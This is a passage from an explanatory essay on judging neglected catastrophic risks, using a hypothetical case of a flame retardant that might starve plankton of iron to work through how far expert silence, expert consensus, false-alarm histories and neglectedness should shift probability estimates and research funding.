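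Errors in estimates of rare catastrophes can easily reach a factor of ten. Suppose a factor of ten is one standard deviation, and Anna reads ten essays about ten equally small dangers. The most alarming estimate will typically be too high by a factor of $10^{1.54}$, or about 35. A danger with a probability of 1 in 35,000 would then look like 1 in 1,000, just enough to count as serious.

The overestimate is largest when the dangers are equal. If the true values of three options are two standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is only 0.05 standard deviations, because the option that looks largest usually is the largest. But the most speculative estimates have the widest errors, so they rank first too often. *The best cause will disappoint you* describes a simulation of charitable projects in which speculative projects were no better than well-studied ones on average, but their estimates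 had errors four times as large. The speculative option ranked first 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move the estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the simplest case,

$$\text{revised estimate}=\alpha\times\text{estimate}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{prior expectation},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_V/\sigma_\mu)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_V$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\sigma_\mu$ is that of the true values. The estimate gets less weight when the errors are larger.

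For probabilities this small, Anna should apply the formula on a scale of powers of ten. Suppose dangers like hers average 1 in 3,000 and follow a bell curve on this scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. A few large risks pull up the average, so the typical danger is about 1 in 42,500, and about 5% of these dangers are serious. The essay implies a chance of 1 in 100. If its errors have a standard deviation of a factor of 100, then $\alpha$ is 1/5, and Anna should move a fifth of the way on this scale from the typical danger to the essay's figure. That brings her to about 1 in 13,000. This estimate is still very uncertain, with about an 11% chance that the true figure is at least 1 in 1,000.

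Ben-Haim objects that people often don't know where to get the probabilities this remedy requires. Anna certainly guessed hers. But taking the essay at face value also means guessing that its errors are negligible, which is much harder to defend.

### When to use a range

A single figure can suggest knowledge that nobody has. Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that calculations put the chance slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the physicists' analysis that could have produced such a figure. When he asked Hans Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high.

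Anna should use a range when reasonable guesses lead to very different answers, as hers do:

| Dangers sharing the 1 in 30 | Standard deviation of the essay's errors | Confidence that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Factor of 10 | 33% |
| 100 | Factor of 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | Factor of 100 | 2% |

She should also use a starting probability if her only evidence is an upper limit. If a study shows that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the true figure could be anywhere between zero and that limit, so treating the limit as the estimate would usually exaggerate the danger.

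A range is less useful if every figure in it would lead to the same decision. Refusing to give a figure doesn't avoid the problem. As Price notes, doing nothing is also a choice, and people often have to choose using rough and disputed probabilities. Anna can reasonably keep 10% as her starting probability, provided she also tries 2% and 33% when she works out how much the experts' silence should change it.

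## Calculating how far silence should change the estimate

Anna can now calculate what the experts' silence does to her 10%. Before a warning can reach her, experts have to notice the danger, examine it and publish what they find, and she has to come across the publication. Suppose the risk is serious. Write $n$ for the chance that experts notice it, $x$ for the chance that they examine it once they have noticed it, $p$ for the chance that they publish a warning once they have examined it, and $r$ for the chance that a published warning reaches her. The probability of silence is then

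$$P(S\mid H)=1-n\,x\,p\,r$$

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, which makes it easy to count the same problem twice. Suppose most toxicologists avoid studying scares about household chemicals because they don't want to look foolish, which lowers $x$. The few who study such a scare anyway probably worry less about that, so they may be more likely to publish than a typical toxicologist.

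Anna also needs the chance that experts would publish a warning about a risk that isn't serious. Suppose this is 5%, so they stay silent 95% of the time. The 5% is lower than the 10% chance she previously allowed for finding some paper on a harmless retardant, because the 10% included papers that found the danger small.

The following two cases start from a probability of 1% that the risk is serious, or odds of 1 to 99. In the first, coverage is poor, perhaps because the mechanism crosses several fields. The four chances are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9:

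$$P(S\mid H)=1-0.5\times0.6\times0.8\times0.9=0.784$$

The likelihood ratio is 0.784/0.95, or about 0.83. Silence lowers the odds to 1 to 120 and the estimate from 1% to about 0.83%. In the second case, coverage is good and every step has a chance of 0.95:

$$P(S\mid H)=1-0.95^4\approx0.185$$

The ratio is now about 0.2, and the estimate falls to about 0.20%. Even with this coverage, she would receive no warning of nearly one serious risk in five. For silence to lower the odds by a factor of 100, each step would need a chance of about 99.8%, which seems too high for something as uncertain as whether a scientist gets round to a question.

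To find out which figure matters most, Anna can change one at a time in the case with poor coverage:

| Change | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83% |
| Chance of noticing rises from 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.62% |
| Chance of examining rises from 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.69% |
| Chance of publishing rises from 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.78% |
| Chance of reaching her rises from 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.81% |
| Chance of a false warning falls from 5% to 0% | 0.79% |
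| Chance of a false warning rises from 5% to 20% | 0.98% |

Because the four chances multiply, the lowest one has the most room to change the answer. If coverage is otherwise good but experts have only a 10% chance of noticing the danger, silence lowers the estimate from 1% to just 0.96%. Anna should therefore spend her time on whichever step she trusts least. Another week of searching databases won't help much if nobody was in a position to notice the danger.

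The chance of a false warning matters little unless it is close to the chance of a true one. If the chance of a true warning fell below the 5% chance of a false one, silence would count as a sign of danger in the formula. Silence can be a sign of danger, as when a manufacturer fails to publish a reassuring study, but here it is more likely that an input was chosen carelessly. A field that rarely studies a subject will also publish few false warnings about it, so the 5% should be lowered too.

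For the retardant, Anna had estimated a 14% chance that a true warning would have reached her. She can compare that with the two cases above, using each of her starting probabilities:

| Starting probability | Anna's coverage (14%) | Poor coverage (22%) | Good coverage (81%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| 33% | 31% | 29% | 8.8% |

Silence barely changes her estimate of the risk, given her own figures for coverage. Her starting probability affects the result far more, so she would learn more by checking whether the compound blocks iron uptake than by refining her estimate of how toxicologists behave.

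### Why a thousand silent experts are not a thousand observations

The silence of thousands of marine scientists would be strong evidence against a danger if their chances of publishing a warning were independent. Suppose each of 1,000 scientists has a 1% chance of publishing a warning about a real danger. With independent chances, the probability that all of them stay silent is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Their silence would then lower a 1% estimate that the danger is real to about 1 in 2 million.

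But these scientists took similar courses, read the same journals and run the same standard tests. Let $b$ be the chance that something they share keeps all of them from noticing the danger, and $w$ the chance that any one of $m$ scientists would otherwise publish a warning. Then

$$P(S\mid H)=b+(1-b)(1-w)^m$$

If $b$ is 0.5, the probability of silence can't fall below 50%, however many scientists there are. The estimate then falls from 1% to 0.53%, rather than to 1 in 2 million. Adding ten thousand scientists with the same training would barely change the estimate, but adding one from a different tradition might change it a lot.

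The same problem affects opinions that experts do express. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, compares people's judgements to readings from a bad thermometer. Averaging 100 readings makes the typical error ten times smaller, provided the errors are independent. If the errors of $m$ equally good judges have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

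$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand experts are worth about ten.

Experts can also base their opinions on one another's. In an example from Lewis, Adam is 80% confident of a claim and Beatrice, an equally good judge, is 40% confident. Beatrice hears Adam's view and moves to 60%. Charlie, who would have said 40% by himself, averages that with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60% to get 60%. The three original opinions average about 53%, but Charlie has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis recommends that people report what they think on their own judgment alone separately from what they think after considering others' views. When Anna writes to plankton biologists, she should ask what they think on their own judgment alone.

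Unanimous expert agreement can be weak evidence, as the American swine flu campaign of 1976 shows. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one died. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* recounts that the outbreak fitted three popular theories: that major epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977; that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years; and that every new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford met leading flu experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme over a rare neurological disease after about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

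The experts had all relied on the same theories, so their votes were closer to one observation than to many independent ones. Some also felt that Ford had already decided. But a forecast can justify precautions even when unanimity is weak evidence for it, and Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was plainly wrong given what people knew and how many might have died.

### Why silence and dismissal can't both support a risk

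Suppose Anna reads the silence as a sign that scientists are afraid to discuss the retardant. Then a toxicologist publishes a short dismissal, and she reads that as a sign that the industry is worried. She is mistaken to let both the silence and the dismissal make her more confident.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the rule she has broken conservation of expected evidence. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates it with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. If the accused had led a wicked life, that proved her guilt. If she had led a good one, that proved it too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. The rule for any observation $E$ is

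$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

Anna's first search for papers obeyed this rule, which also holds when there are three possible results. Suppose she begins at 10% and gives the following chances to what experts might do:

| What experts do | Chance if serious | Chance if not serious | Anna's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning | 22% | 5% | 33% |
| Publish a dismissal | 8% | 20% | 4.3% |
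| Say nothing | 70% | 75% | 9.4% |

She expects a warning 6.7% of the time, a dismissal 18.8% and silence 74.5%. The last column averages 10% when weighted by those chances. If silence and dismissal both left her estimate above 10%, a warning would have to leave it below 10%, which hardly anyone who worries about the retardant would accept.

If she distrusts the experts, she can still raise both likelihood ratios to 1, which would leave her estimate at 10%. To raise both above 1, she would have to treat the experts' warnings as reassuring.

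Experts' silence can be bad news because nobody will restrict the retardant without a warning, which makes a real danger more likely to end in disaster. On that view, a warning would have to be good news, because it would lead to restrictions. This reasoning is about how people will respond, and it doesn't support the claim that the compound starves plankton of iron.

Anna can fill in such a table when she writes down what would change her mind, before she hears a toxicologist's dismissal. Afterwards, she can always find a story that makes the dismissal seem sinister.

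### Deferring to experts who have no stated view

The likelihood ratio measures how far silence should change Anna's estimate, but she still has to decide how much to trust her own reading of the essay. Lewis thinks that people should nearly always follow an idealised consensus of experts, and that they should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge.

Lewis's argument starts from symmetry. Suppose Adam and Beatrice disagree about whether a tree is an oak, though they have the same evidence. An outsider who knew only their opinions, and that they were equally good judges, would split the difference. Over thousands of trees, this would be more accurate than always favouring Adam. Adam's only further reason to favour his own opinion is that it is his. Where others know much more, Lewis compares one's own judgement to a sundial and theirs to an atomic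 clock, and there is no point in averaging the two.

This advice is hard to apply when experts haven't given a view. Lewis suggests consulting experts in more distant fields, or imagining that many people at least as reasonable as oneself had studied the question and asking whether they would agree. He did both when he estimated how much good a doctor does, a question hardly anyone had studied. His low figure fitted the expert view that medicine had played a minor part in improving health, which reassured him. But he also became less confident, because he expected reasonable people to be sceptical of his methods.

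For private evidence, Lewis recommends forecasting what experts would think once they saw it. Suppose Anna expects that ten plankton biologists who read the essay carefully would be 2% confident, on average, that the risk is serious. He would have her adopt roughly 2%, even if she still finds the essay 10% convincing. If her forecast already allows for what the biologists would infer from their colleagues' silence, she shouldn't apply the likelihood ratio again. She can also test the forecast with little effort by sending some of them the essay.

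In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) rejects deference as the default. He expects a group to be right when its members gain by being right and anyone who spots an error can correct it. He therefore trusts the short-term relative prices of widely traded shares, because an investor who found a 1% error could make a fortune by correcting it. He didn't trust the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money, because its governors earned no bonus for helping the economy and nobody could overrule them.

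Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the inference from silence "Chesterton's Absence of a Fence", meaning that if a fence were a good idea here, somebody would already have built one. His wife had severe winter depression that a standard lightbox hadn't helped. He found no study of much brighter light at home, but he didn't take this as evidence that it would fail, and hung up 130 bulbs. Her symptoms mostly went away. He considers the same inference about AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems safe goals, which received almost no academic effort before 2015. An outsider could have inferred that there was no useful work to do, but on his account that inference was sound only to the extent that academics had reason to look for such work.

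For the retardant, $n$ and $x$ are low if no grant, job or regulation rewards anyone for connecting textile chemistry to plankton. The silence is then weak evidence about the risk, and Anna should judge the mechanism directly.

Neither of Yudkowsky's examples is strong evidence that outsiders can do this well. He says he chose the Japanese one because it suited his case. Real growth rose to 2.3% after the bank changed course, but one reader of the book noted that output per working-age adult had grown 1.4% a year during the slump, not far below the American 2.0%. Another argued that Yudkowsky had really followed economists with good records, so deference would have led to the same answer. The light bulbs are a single case, and he would be moderately surprised if they worked reliably for others.

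A later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, contains an argument that counts against Anna. Yudkowsky writes that it takes far less work to pick the right expert in an existing dispute than to make an original contribution to a healthy field. He compares this to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race instead of winning it yourself. That is why he felt able to judge the Bank of Japan. But no experts are arguing about the retardant, so Anna can't pick a side and would have to do the original work herself.

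He also warns against finding incompetence everywhere: "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it." He once feared that his girlfriend was having a stroke while the emergency staff seemed unconcerned, and she turned out to have a migraine. But when a dermatologist's cream failed to cure his dandruff, a shampoo he found online worked. He concludes that he has to check each case.

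Lewis accepts that expertise can be missing where one would expect it. Public health experts know a great deal about smoking but often much less about nicotine alone, and he describes his own field, biological catastrophes, as barely developed. It can also be hard to identify the right experts. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while the physicists working on one would have said it was.

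So Yudkowsky and Lewis disagree less about silent experts than about experts who have given an opinion. Both would have Anna ask whether anyone was likely to look. Yudkowsky's questions about incentives seem the better guide to $n$, $x$ and $p$, because they concern how a field works. Lewis's forecast seems the better guide to how convincing the essay is, because the biologists have a record of judging marine chemistry and Anna doesn't. The two still disagree about how often outsiders with unusual views are right. Lewis thinks even the best of them are wrong more often than not, but he offers this as an impression and gives no count.

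### Checking the inputs against past warnings

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published case studies of hazards that authorities had acted on too late. There were 14, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. People often cite such cases as proof that neglected dangers tend to be real.

However, they are weak evidence about expert silence. Hansen and Tickner describe every case in that volume as one where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Somebody had therefore noticed the danger and spoken up, but governments or companies did nothing. This gives Anna good reason to doubt that authorities listen to experts, but no reason to lower her estimate of the chance that experts notice a danger or publish a warning.

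The editors had also asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, precautions against dangers that turned out not to exist, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner looked for examples themselves for a second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched the literature for terms such as "false alarms" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books.

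To count as a real false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. Regulators must have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity didn't pose that risk. For each case, Hansen and Tickner looked first at international scientific reviews, then at national ones, and then at journal articles. Their list of the 88 cases adds up as follows:

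| Category | Cases | Reason for putting a case there |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it |
| Undecided | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Someone raised an alarm but regulators took no action |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | The activity posed other risks |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Reducing one risk created another |
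| False alarm | 4 | Passed both tests |

The four false alarms were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced.

Four out of 88 is strikingly few, since critics of regulation had supplied most of the cases. But the four include only mistaken regulation, not false warnings that regulators never acted on. One of the 11 unregulated alarms was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but health agencies had never stopped recommending the vaccine, so the claim wasn't counted among the four. Anna would call it a false warning. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false warnings against 28 real risks. Fifteen is probably too high, because at least one of the products, the Dalkon Shield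 contraceptive, did injure women.

The criteria also make it hard for a case to qualify as a false alarm. The study kept 32 cases off the list because their evidence was disputed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the original journal version of the study for calling risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. He argued that the researchers sometimes treated cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements, and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective, and published their categories so that others could repeat the work. The safest reading is that many supposed false alarms were not false, though the proportion of false warnings remains unknown.

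In an older count, the sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971, using a list another researcher compiled in the 1970s. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a more even split. Warnings were right more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of press coverage made no difference. Anna's essay came from neither a laboratory nor an agency, which counts somewhat against it, although Rachel Carson wasn't working as a research scientist either when she warned about pesticides.

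Neither count provides a starting probability for the retardant. A risk can be real in Hansen and Tickner's sense and still be far from catastrophic. They classify acid rain as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, though most forests showed no known harm. A warning that a chemical harms somebody is much more likely to be right than a warning that it will destroy the world's food supply.

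The counts also don't supply the 5% chance of a false warning. That figure is the share of harmless products that attract a warning, whereas Mazur counted the share of warnings that proved false. To convert one to the other, Anna would need to know how many harmless products never attracted a warning, which Mazur did not count.

The same gap makes the famous cases of ignored warnings misleading. Suppose experts ignore 1,000 alarms, of which 20 are real. Historians write up 14 of the real ones, because people died and there were inquiries, but only one of the 980 false ones. Someone who reads all 15 histories will conclude that ignoring an alarm is a mistake 93% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. Lewis similarly points out that a list of mavericks whom experts ridiculed but who turned out to be right leaves out everyone who was ridiculed and wrong.

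The true figure could be higher than 2% if some of the 980 are real dangers whose harm nobody has yet noticed or traced to its cause. That is plausible for a slow-acting compound in the sea, but a collection of known disasters can't show how many such dangers there are.

A fairer check would begin with substances instead of warnings. Researchers could draw a random sample of chemicals that came into wide use in, say, the 1960s, and record when experts first warned about each one, if they did. They would then separate the chemicals now known to be harmful from those that decades of study have cleared. The share of harmful chemicals with an early warning would estimate $n\,x\,p$, and the share of harmless ones with a warning would replace the guess of 5%. Researchers would have to leave out chemicals that nobody has studied well enough to classify, including the retardant.

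## Deciding how much research attention a neglected risk deserves

The experts' silence only slightly lowered Anna's confidence that the retardant is a serious risk, from 10% to about 9%. She still doesn't know whether anyone should pay to study it, because that also depends on what a study would cost, what researchers could learn from it, and which other dangers the money could be used to address. Some researchers study catastrophes as a subject in its own right, so she can start by checking what they cover.

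### What existential risk researchers study

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic writing, for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". (A global catastrophic risk usually means a risk that a large fraction of humanity will die or that well-being will fall sharply worldwide.) They found 3,437 documents and grouped them by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A reference shared by hundreds of documents adds less to their measured similarity than one shared by only two.

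About half the documents shared too few references with the rest to join any group, so the researchers went through those by hand. They also removed groups on unrelated subjects, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient. That left 1,105 documents and ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, and food supply after a disaster. AI is the largest subject, with about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change is a close second.

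The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of these mention catastrophes only in passing, but a separate, hand-tagged collection shows the same trend. The community is still small. Jehn and colleagues found that authors in the US and the UK contribute around 60% of the publications, and that many of the most prolific authors work at a handful of institutes. About three quarters of the authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific.

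The search also missed a lot. It didn't find a paper Jehn had co-written on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because the paper used neither phrase. Much technical work on AI safety appears on internet forums that OpenAlex doesn't index. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although researchers have studied it since 1945, long before either phrase came into use. But in an earlier count that Jehn and colleagues cite, nuclear war accounted for 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations digital library.

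Gaps in this literature therefore need the same sorting as the gap Anna found. Asteroids hardly appear, probably because astronomers have studied them and found a major impact unlikely any time soon, so their near-absence is reassuring. The lack of work on nuclear war isn't reassuring, because experts on it publish elsewhere. The absence of ecosystem collapse is harder to interpret. Jehn and colleagues find it surprising and suggest that, as with nuclear war, an older community may already be studying the risk under other names.

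### Silence among people who look for catastrophes

A marine chemist who comes across the essay has little reason to pursue it, unlike a researcher whose job is to look for catastrophes. Suppose that once such researchers notice a real danger, there is an 80% chance that they examine it, a 95% chance that they then publish a warning, and a 95% chance that Anna sees it, for a combined chance of 72%. If there is a 50% chance that they would have noticed the retardant, the chance that Anna would have seen a warning about a real danger is 36%. They may also raise false alarms more readily, so suppose they would warn about 20% of the harmless candidates they notice, or 10% of all harmless ones. The catastrophe researchers' silence would then lower her confidence from 10% to 7.3%, compared with 9.1% after the marine scientists' silence.

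But few of these researchers know much about iron chemistry. If they had a 10% chance of noticing the danger, their silence would lower her confidence only to 9.5%. Looking for catastrophes makes people more likely to follow up a danger they have heard of, but it does little to help them notice one that nobody has described to them.

Organizers of horizon scans try to fix this by asking people for dangers that others have missed. Dal Prá and colleagues ran one in 2024, which a participant describes in *What could go wrong?*. The 32 scientists submitted 96 issues, then chose the 15 that a majority thought most important. These included AI in nuclear weapons systems, cascading collisions between satellites, and the rapid warming that would follow if a programme to dim sunlight suddenly stopped. None was a chemical pollutant. The closest to the retardant was the possibility that the ocean will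 absorb less carbon dioxide, which could also disrupt marine food webs.

That is only slight evidence against the essay. The scientists submitted an average of three issues each, so a marine biologist on the panel could have worried about ten dangers and left out seven. Choosing by majority also favours dangers many people already know something about, and nine of the final 15 concern AI or climate change. For Anna, the 81 issues the panel dropped might be more useful than the 15 it kept, because one specialist may have submitted something nobody else could judge.

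Other panels identify different risks. A survey for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024) rated three of 40 risks as potentially existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters, and loss of power by humans. Two of the three are environmental, although ecosystem collapse hardly appears in the literature that Jehn and colleagues counted. The risks a group notices probably depend heavily on who is in it. So, as with the marine scientists, if a hundred existential risk researchers with similar backgrounds don't mention a risk, that may be only slightly stronger evidence that it is unimportant than if five didn't.

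### Whether climate research overlooks severe warming

It is usually hard to say whether a danger gets too little attention for its probability, because nobody knows the probability. Severe global warming is a partial exception. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compared the probability of different amounts of warming with how often they appear in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC assesses published research rather than doing its own, so its reports are a rough guide to the whole literature.

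The researchers had a program count every temperature written in the form "3 °C". They took the probabilities from the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who had estimated how much warming a given concentration of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. At 700 parts per million, there was about a two-thirds chance of at least 3 °C of warming, but temperatures that high made up just over 10% of mentions. Warming of at least 6 °C had a 10% chance but accounted for less than 1% of mentions. More than half of mentions were of 1.5 °C.

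Many of the high temperatures mentioned did not refer to global warming. One report mentioned 8 °C three times, but one of those mentions was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the best temperature for salmon. The raw count therefore understates the gap at high temperatures.

However, the size of the mismatch depends on the concentration. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that attention and probability roughly match at 550 parts per million if the count leaves out a special report on 1.5 °C that governments had requested. They also write that the climate policies governments had announced by then would lead to about that concentration. So the mismatch may be small if those policies succeed, but is large otherwise.

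Their follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), avoids part of this problem by looking at changes over time. They found that the IPCC's first four assessments gave roughly equal coverage to temperatures above and below 2 °C. In the sixth, only 14% of mentions were above 2 °C, although existing policies were expected to lead to 2.5 to 2.9 °C of warming by 2100. Excluding the special report on 1.5 °C would lower the share of mentions at 1.5 °C only from 49% to 45%, so that report explains little of the shift.

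A critic in the online discussions of *Betting on the best case* and its sequel objected that the researchers were wrong to count mentions of temperatures. Most studies of climate damage use a scenario called RCP8.5, in which emissions are very high and the world warms by about 4.3 °C. A search for "4 °C" will miss a study that gives only the scenario's name. One of the researchers replied that they had checked, and that mentions of RCP8.5 rose by about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, a much smaller change than the shift in the temperatures mentioned.

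This reply seems to help the critic. If the high scenario remained about as common while mentions of 1.5 °C rose sharply, the reports may have discussed the targets of the 2015 Paris Agreement more often without any decline in research on severe warming. Another commenter suggested a good test of this, counting how many of the low temperatures appear near phrases such as "Paris Agreement" or "policy targets". If most of them do, the shift is weak evidence about research. The researcher also placed the gap mainly between 2 and 3.5 °C, which is a more modest claim than that 6 °C is neglected.

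*Extinction of the human species* notes that the IPCC has narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 °C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely without ruling them out. The campaign blog Climate Code Red (June 2026) disputed headlines suggesting that the worst case had been ruled out, arguing that the climate is gaining heat faster than in the worst-case scenario even though emissions are following a middle path.

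Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists have barely explored whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or human extinction. They propose research on whether warming could cause a mass extinction of species, how it could kill large numbers of people, how it might set off wars or financial crises that make one another worse, and how to combine all this with other global dangers in a single assessment.

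Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that catastrophic outcomes deserve study. But they argue that scientific and public debate already emphasizes catastrophe, partly through heavy use of RCP8.5, and that overstating the likelihood of disaster has its own dangers. Kemp and colleagues, in the title of their reply, call these risks "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

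Both sides can be right because they are counting different things. A study of wheat yields at 4.3 °C adds to the research on high-emission scenarios without examining whether several failed harvests in a row would lead to war between nuclear powers. Burgess and colleagues therefore have a good answer to anyone who thinks scientists ignore high temperatures, but a weaker one to the claim that few people study collapse. To settle that, someone would have to count the studies that trace the damage through to its effects on governments, trade and war, rather than all those that cover high temperatures or use a high-emission scenario.

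### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

When Jehn and colleagues posted their 2021 study on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argued that parts of climate change remain neglected even though the field as a whole is well funded. They were appealing to a rule that effective altruists use to choose causes, which favours problems that are important, tractable (extra work makes progress) and neglected (little work or funding goes to them already).

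The advice group 80,000 Hours turns the rule into a product:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}\times\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}}\times\frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The three factors on the right measure importance, tractability and neglectedness. The middle terms cancel, so the formula is true by definition. It is useful because the parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

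Neglectedness matters so much because people often assume that research has logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources achieves the same amount. If $R$ is a field's funding and $k$ is a constant,

$$V(R)=k\ln R,\qquad \frac{dV}{dR}=\frac{k}{R}$$

The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the funding a risk already receives. If two risks are equally important and tractable, and one receives $100 million a year and the other $1 million, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good when spent on the second.

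Suppose experts' silence cuts the probability of the second risk fivefold, and therefore its importance, as in the earlier case with good coverage. An extra dollar spent on it still does 20 times as much good as a dollar spent on the first, so Anna's two friends can both be right. To cancel this advantage entirely, the silence would have to cut the probability a hundredfold, which requires almost perfect coverage.

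That argument leans heavily on the logarithm, which can't be right for a very small field. Taken literally, it gives the first dollar infinite value. In reality, the first efforts may achieve very little. If sampling iron-poor water requires a ship that costs $500,000 to hire, a grant of $100,000 won't get anyone to sea. One way to allow for this is to add a start-up amount $R_0$ to the formula:

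$$V(R)=k\ln\left(1+\frac{R}{R_0}\right),\qquad \frac{dV}{dR}=\frac{k}{R_0+R}$$

With a start-up amount of $10 million, the neglected field's advantage shrinks from 100-fold to 10-fold (110/11). The fivefold cut in probability then reduces it to twofold.

However, early work can be unusually productive. A single experiment might show that the compound doesn't affect iron uptake at all, which would make the ship unnecessary. The initial research effort should therefore be small when the proposed path to harm includes a step that is cheap to test.

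Neglect may also be a sign that a problem is intractable, because researchers tend to avoid questions they can't make progress on. If Anna takes the neglect as evidence that progress is five times less likely than she would otherwise have thought, the 20 falls to 4, and the twofold advantage under the cautious formula falls to 0.4, which is a disadvantage.

How much to deduct depends on why nobody is working on the problem. If three laboratories tried to measure the compound and gave up, that would suggest the problem is hard, but the lack of research is no evidence of difficulty if nobody ever considered it. Anna can also judge the difficulty more directly. Biologists routinely grow plankton in water with very little iron, so testing the compound should be straightforward. Preventing the harm also looks feasible, since other companies sell different flame retardants.

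Another weakness of the rule is that neglectedness depends on how one defines the problem. Nobody spends anything on the retardant's effect on plankton, but governments spend a great deal on marine pollution, and some of that work would help. Someone who looked only at the literature on existential risk would think nuclear war far more neglected than it is. Almost any problem looks neglected if defined narrowly enough, so Anna should count all the work that would produce useful evidence about the retardant, whatever its label.

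### What a first study is worth

Comparing fields can show where an extra dollar does more good, but not whether a particular study is worth its cost. To judge that, Anna needs to express the study's expected benefit in money.

In the earlier example with poor coverage, the experts' silence lowered the chance that a risk was serious from 1% to about 0.8%. Suppose that a serious risk has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this century, that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion (roughly a year of the world's economic output), and that a first study would have a 70% chance of detecting a real danger. Suppose also that once people know of the danger, they avert half the risk. In dollars, the expected benefit is

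$$0.008\times0.001\times0.7\times0.5\times100\text{ trillion}=280\text{ million}$$

With good coverage, the silence lowers the probability to 0.2% and the benefit to $70 million. A $2 million study would then be worth 35 times its cost, compared with 140 times in the first case. On these figures, the case for studying the risk is strong even when the silence is informative.

The assumption that people avert half the risk is a convention. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) also halves the risk in its main calculation, following a 2007 article by Jason Matheny, who thought halving a risk made more sense than eliminating it. But halving a risk costs money too, and governments often fail to act on a warning, as the European Environment Agency's case studies showed. The chance of detection is also a guess. Pessimistic changes, made one after another, have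 a large combined effect:

| Change | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $280 million |
| Chance that the risk is serious falls from 0.8% to 0.2% | $70 million |
| Chance of detection also falls from 70% to 30% | $30 million |
| Share of the risk averted also falls from 50% to 5% | $3 million |
| Future losses also count for 3% less each year | About $1 million |

By the last row, the study is worth about half its cost. No single change is absurd, but making all of them would be about as pessimistic as the original figures were optimistic.

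The last change is to apply a discount rate, which is a moral judgement as well as an economic one. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* uses a rate of zero in its main calculation because its authors want to value people in every generation equally. They also find that higher rates reduce the benefit. If the catastrophe is equally likely in any year of the century, as in the table, a 3% rate removes about two thirds of the value.

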